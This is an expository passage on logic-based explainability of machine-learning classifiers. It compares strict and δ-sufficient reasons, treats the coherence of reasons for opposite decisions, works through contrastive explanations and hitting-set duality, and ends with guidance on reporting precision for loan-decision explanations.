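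Exceptions matter even more when someone can choose the free features. Suppose a filter marks a message as spam, and two phrases in it are a reason with a precision of exactly 0.99. A spammer who keeps both phrases and varies the rest at random needs about 100 attempts on average to find a version that gets through, and can then send that version to everyone. If the reason were strict, no message with both phrases would get through.

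### Reasons for opposite decisions

Two strict reasons for different decisions must conflict on some feature. If they didn't, an input could match both and would have to receive both decisions. Cooper and Amgoud proved that strict reasons keep this property, called coherence, when constraints exclude impossible inputs, in the sense that no possible input can match both reasons.

When δ is below 1, reasons for opposite decisions can apply to the same input. Suppose all features are yes-or-no and all completions are equally likely. Let *A* be a δ-sufficient reason for approval and *B* one for refusal, and suppose they give the same value to every feature they share. Let *a* be the number of features found only in *A*, *b* the number found only in *B*, and *M* the number of inputs that match both.

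An input that matches *A* can have any values for the *b* features found only in *B*, so 2^*b* · *M* inputs match *A*. Similarly, 2^*a* · *M* inputs match *B*. Each of the *M* inputs that match both receives only one decision, so it is a failure for at least one of the two reasons. *A* can have at most (1 − δ) · 2^*b* · *M* failures, and *B* at most (1 − δ) · 2^*a* · *M*. Together these must cover all *M* inputs, which gives

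2^*a* + 2^*b* ≥ 1/(1 − δ).

If the left side is larger than the right, and enough other features are free to divide the *M* inputs in suitable proportions, then both reasons are valid for some classifier.

At δ = 0.95 the right side is 20. With three private features each, the left side is 8 + 8 = 16, so the two reasons can't both be valid. With four each it is 32, so they can. For example, a classifier with nine features might approve when features 1 to 4 are all 1, decline when features 5 to 8 are all 1, and follow feature 9 when both conditions hold. Each group of four features then has 32 completions, of which one fails, so both reasons have a precision of 0.969. An applicant whose first eight features are all 1 matches a valid reason to approve and a valid reason to decline.

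| δ | 1/(1 − δ) | Private features needed in each reason, if equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9 |

Short reasons are therefore fairly safe under uniform completions. At δ = 0.95, two opposite reasons with at most three features each always conflict.

This protection disappears when some combinations of values are rare. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a guarantor and 1,000 have a recent default, including 40 who have both. The bank approves 20 of these 40, approves everyone else with a guarantor and declines everyone else with a default. Then {guarantor} is a single-feature reason for approval with a precision of 0.98, and {default} is a single-feature reason for refusal with the same precision.

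Avoiding such clashes can make reasons much longer. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* uses a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. Giving milk is enough to classify an antelope as a mammal, and having feathers is enough to classify a crow as a bird. These reasons can clash in the same way as those for the mouse and the eagle. One remedy is to allow only reasons that are incompatible with every possible reason for another class. The antelope's reason then grows to 14 features, and removing any one of them brings back a clash.

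Another remedy is to fit a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on all 101 animals and give strict reasons for the tree's decisions. The tree tests for milk first, so every reason for "bird" must include the absence of milk. These reasons can't clash, but they explain the tree, which may differ from the classifier on other animals.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for the same problem in classifiers made of if-then rules. They used a solver to check whether one input could satisfy both rules in each pair with different predictions. One could for about half of the pairs in rule sets from Orange, a popular tool, and for 99% in those from Boomer, another popular tool that deliberately combines many overlapping rules to gain accuracy. Some of these inputs may never occur, because the solver excluded only contradictory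 values of a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. Siala and colleagues also found that Anchors does not prevent such overlaps between its explanations.

The check is also useful for ordinary reasons. A bank can compare each new reason with the reasons it has already given for the opposite decision and look for pairs that don't disagree on any feature.

### Adding one reason to another

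As with the three-bit function, adding a true fact to a δ-sufficient reason can lower its precision. Even combining two high-precision reasons for the same decision can produce a set with low precision. Suppose a classifier has ten yes-or-no features, all of them 1 in the input being explained. It declines only when features 1 to 8 are all 1 and at least one of the last two is 0. Fixing features 1 to 4 leaves 64 completions, of which three fail, so the precision is 0.953. Features 5 to 8 have the same precision. Fixing all eight leaves only four completions, of which three fail, so the precision drops to 0.25. A reader who knows that both reasons apply would probably expect the combination to be more reliable than either one.

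The counting argument for opposite reasons also limits how far precision can fall here. If *A* and *B* are δ-sufficient reasons for the same decision, at most (1 − δ) · 2^*b* · *M* of the *M* inputs that match both can fail. The precision of the combined set is therefore at least

1 − (1 − δ) · 2^*b*,

and the same bound holds with *a* in place of *b*. At δ = 0.95 this guarantees 0.9 if one of the reasons has a single private feature, but only 0.2 if each has four.

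### Reasons and changes

Someone refused a loan may care less about why than about what would have to be different. A *contrastive explanation* is a subset-minimal set of features that can change the decision when all the others stay fixed. In the first loan example, the subset-minimal strict reasons were {guarantor} and {income, record}. The contrastive explanations are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, record}, because the applicant loses the loan only by losing the guarantor and at least one of the other two.

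*From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that each of these lists determines the other. The minimal strict reasons are the minimal *hitting sets* of the minimal changes. A hitting set includes at least one feature from every change, and it is minimal if removing any of its features would leave some change without one. {guarantor} hits both changes, and so does {income, record}. Likewise, the minimal changes are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal strict reasons. The proof builds on a 1987 result by Raymond Reiter about diagnosing faulty systems.

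This works because a set of fixed features that misses one of the changes leaves all the features in that change free. Some completion then flips the decision, so the set is not a strict reason. Conversely, if a set is not a strict reason, its free features must contain a change, which the set misses.

This link lets a program generate every minimal reason from a complete list of minimal changes. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the changes and then a smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a minimum reason directly. Changes can also be easier to find than reasons. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest change for a decision tree takes polynomial time, unlike finding a minimum strict reason.

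The link also helps with questions about fairness. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say that, when a bank declines a loan, it is crucial to know whether gender appears in any explanation of the decision. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature appears in some minimal strict reason exactly when it appears in some minimal change. For a decision tree, the number of minimal changes is at most polynomial in the number of nodes, so a program can check them all.

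Below δ = 1, the link can fail to hold because adding features to a reason may stop it from being one. A set of features now counts as a change if freeing it, with the rest fixed, gives a failure rate above 1 − δ. For the three-bit function and the input 111 at δ = 5/8, the tolerated failure rate is 3/8. Freeing any single bit gives a failure rate of 1/2, so the minimal changes are {1}, {2} and {3}, and the only set that hits all three is {1, 2, 3}. But the empty set has a failure rate of exactly 3/8, so it is the only subset-minimal reason. A program that relied on the link would therefore return the whole input instead of the empty set. The fairness check also fails, because every bit appears in a minimal change but none appears in a minimal reason.

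Izza and colleagues proved in 2021 that the link holds again if failures are counted as a share of all inputs, because adding features never increases this share. With a tolerance of 1/8, the three pairs of bits are both the minimal reasons and the minimal changes for the three-bit function, and each pair shares a bit with each of the others. But counting failures this way doesn't ensure a useful precision.

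### The dispute over rigour

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that formal methods are the only viable way to explain decisions in high-risk settings. With Izza, Huang and others, they call unsound explanations "hopeless whenever rigor is a key requirement". One of their arguments is that a person can check a strict explanation independently. Siala and colleagues write that incorrect explanations "can and will mislead human decision makers". *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) lists legal decisions, medical diagnosis and loan approval among the uses where explanations must be correct and contain nothing unnecessary.

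The best-known illustration is the story of the two friends who receive opposite decisions for identical reasons. It is a strong argument against tools that don't verify their explanations, but it doesn't apply to δ-sufficient reasons when precision is measured correctly and there is a single completion distribution. Identical reasons have no private features, so the inequality above becomes 2 ≥ 1/(1 − δ), which fails for every δ above one half. The bank could still send the friends different reasons that both apply to each of them, which is less absurd but could also lead to a complaint.

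A probabilistic reason is harder for a customer to dispute than a strict one. If a bank gives a strict reason for approval, a single refused applicant who matches it proves the bank wrong, but one such refusal does not disprove a claim of 95% precision. Even with 100 randomly chosen matching applicants, it would take about ten refusals to cast serious doubt on the claim, since a true precision of 95% would produce ten or more less than 3% of the time. An individual customer rarely has access to so many cases.

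Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also object to methods that need training data to estimate how inputs occur. The data may be unavailable or unrepresentative, or the population may have changed since the data were collected. This is a weakness of any precision based on data, but not of one based on uniform completions. A strict reason for a fixed classifier also remains valid when the population changes.

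Koriche and colleagues reply that strict reasons are often too complex for people to use, as on the loan form with ten code fields. The completions that require a strict reason to include a feature may also be impossible, like the unmarried husband in the census example. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede both points, listing long explanations and impossible inputs among the open problems of formal methods. They mention δ-sufficient reasons as a possible solution to the problem of long explanations.

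The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Several of the critics have developed algorithms for relaxed reasons, and the critics mainly object to unverified explanations that people mistake for guarantees. A strict label can mislead in the same way if the certificate covers only tiny changes to each pixel, as it does for many image networks. Even a strict reason shows only that the classifier would repeat its decision, not that the decision was right.

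Neither side supports its case with an experiment comparing a long strict reason with a short one that has a stated failure rate. The Anchors user study compared short rules with LIME, so it doesn't show whether readers understand what a 5% failure rate allows.

### Which uses need a strict reason

The choice depends mainly on who determines the free features, what readers will infer from the explanation and what a single exception would cost.

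| Use | Suitable requirement | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that gender could not have changed a decision | Strict, with gender free | The applicant's counterpart of another gender may be an exception |
| Relying on a reason in a spam or fraud filter | Strict, over everything an attacker can change | Attackers look for exceptions |
| Explaining a safety-critical decision, where one exception could injure someone | Strict, over all physically possible inputs | The average hides rare failures |
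| Combining or comparing reasons automatically | Strict | Compatible reasons may clash or weaken each other |
| Giving a customer a short summary | Stated failure rate, with completions that resemble real customers | The reader wants the general pattern |
| Finding out which features a model relies on | Stated failure rate, ideally under two distributions | Exceptions can be investigated later |

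The same loan decision can appear in more than one row of the table. A short reason with a stated failure rate seems acceptable in the first letter, but a bank that has to defend the decision in court needs a stronger guarantee. If the classifier is small enough for a solver, the bank could send the short reason and keep a strict one on file. For a large network, a strict reason over the full range of inputs may be infeasible to compute. A very high sampled precision can't replace a strict reason in the first four rows, so the alternatives are to use a simpler classifier or to give no logical guarantee.

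When a failure rate is acceptable, it helps to examine the failures as well as count them. For the loan form, checking {guarantor} with 18,445 uniform completions produces about 184 failures, all with the code 999 in at least one field. The bank can add this exception to the explanation in a few words. If the failures instead clustered around gender or another protected feature, the bank would have reason to investigate the classifier.

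### What to report

Anyone who publishes a δ-sufficient reason should state:

- the threshold δ and the precision actually measured;
- the completion distribution, including any dataset and constraints behind it;
- the estimation error ε and the error chance β, or the fact that the precision is exact;
- the precision of the empty set for the same decision;
- whether the set is minimum, subset-minimal, locally minimal or none of these.

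If a search chose the feature set, the quoted precision should be measured on completions the search didn't use. For a strict reason, the report should state each free feature's allowed range and any inputs the solver excluded.

For the loan form with ten code fields, the technical note behind the customer's letter could read as follows:

> The application was approved because the applicant has a guarantor. When we fill in all other fields uniformly at random, about 99.0% of applications with a guarantor are approved. We estimated this rate from 18,445 new completions, and it is within one percentage point of the true value with 95% confidence. When all fields are random, the approval rate is 61.9%. The required precision was 95%, and no smaller set of features reaches it. All the exceptions we found had the code 999 in at least one field.
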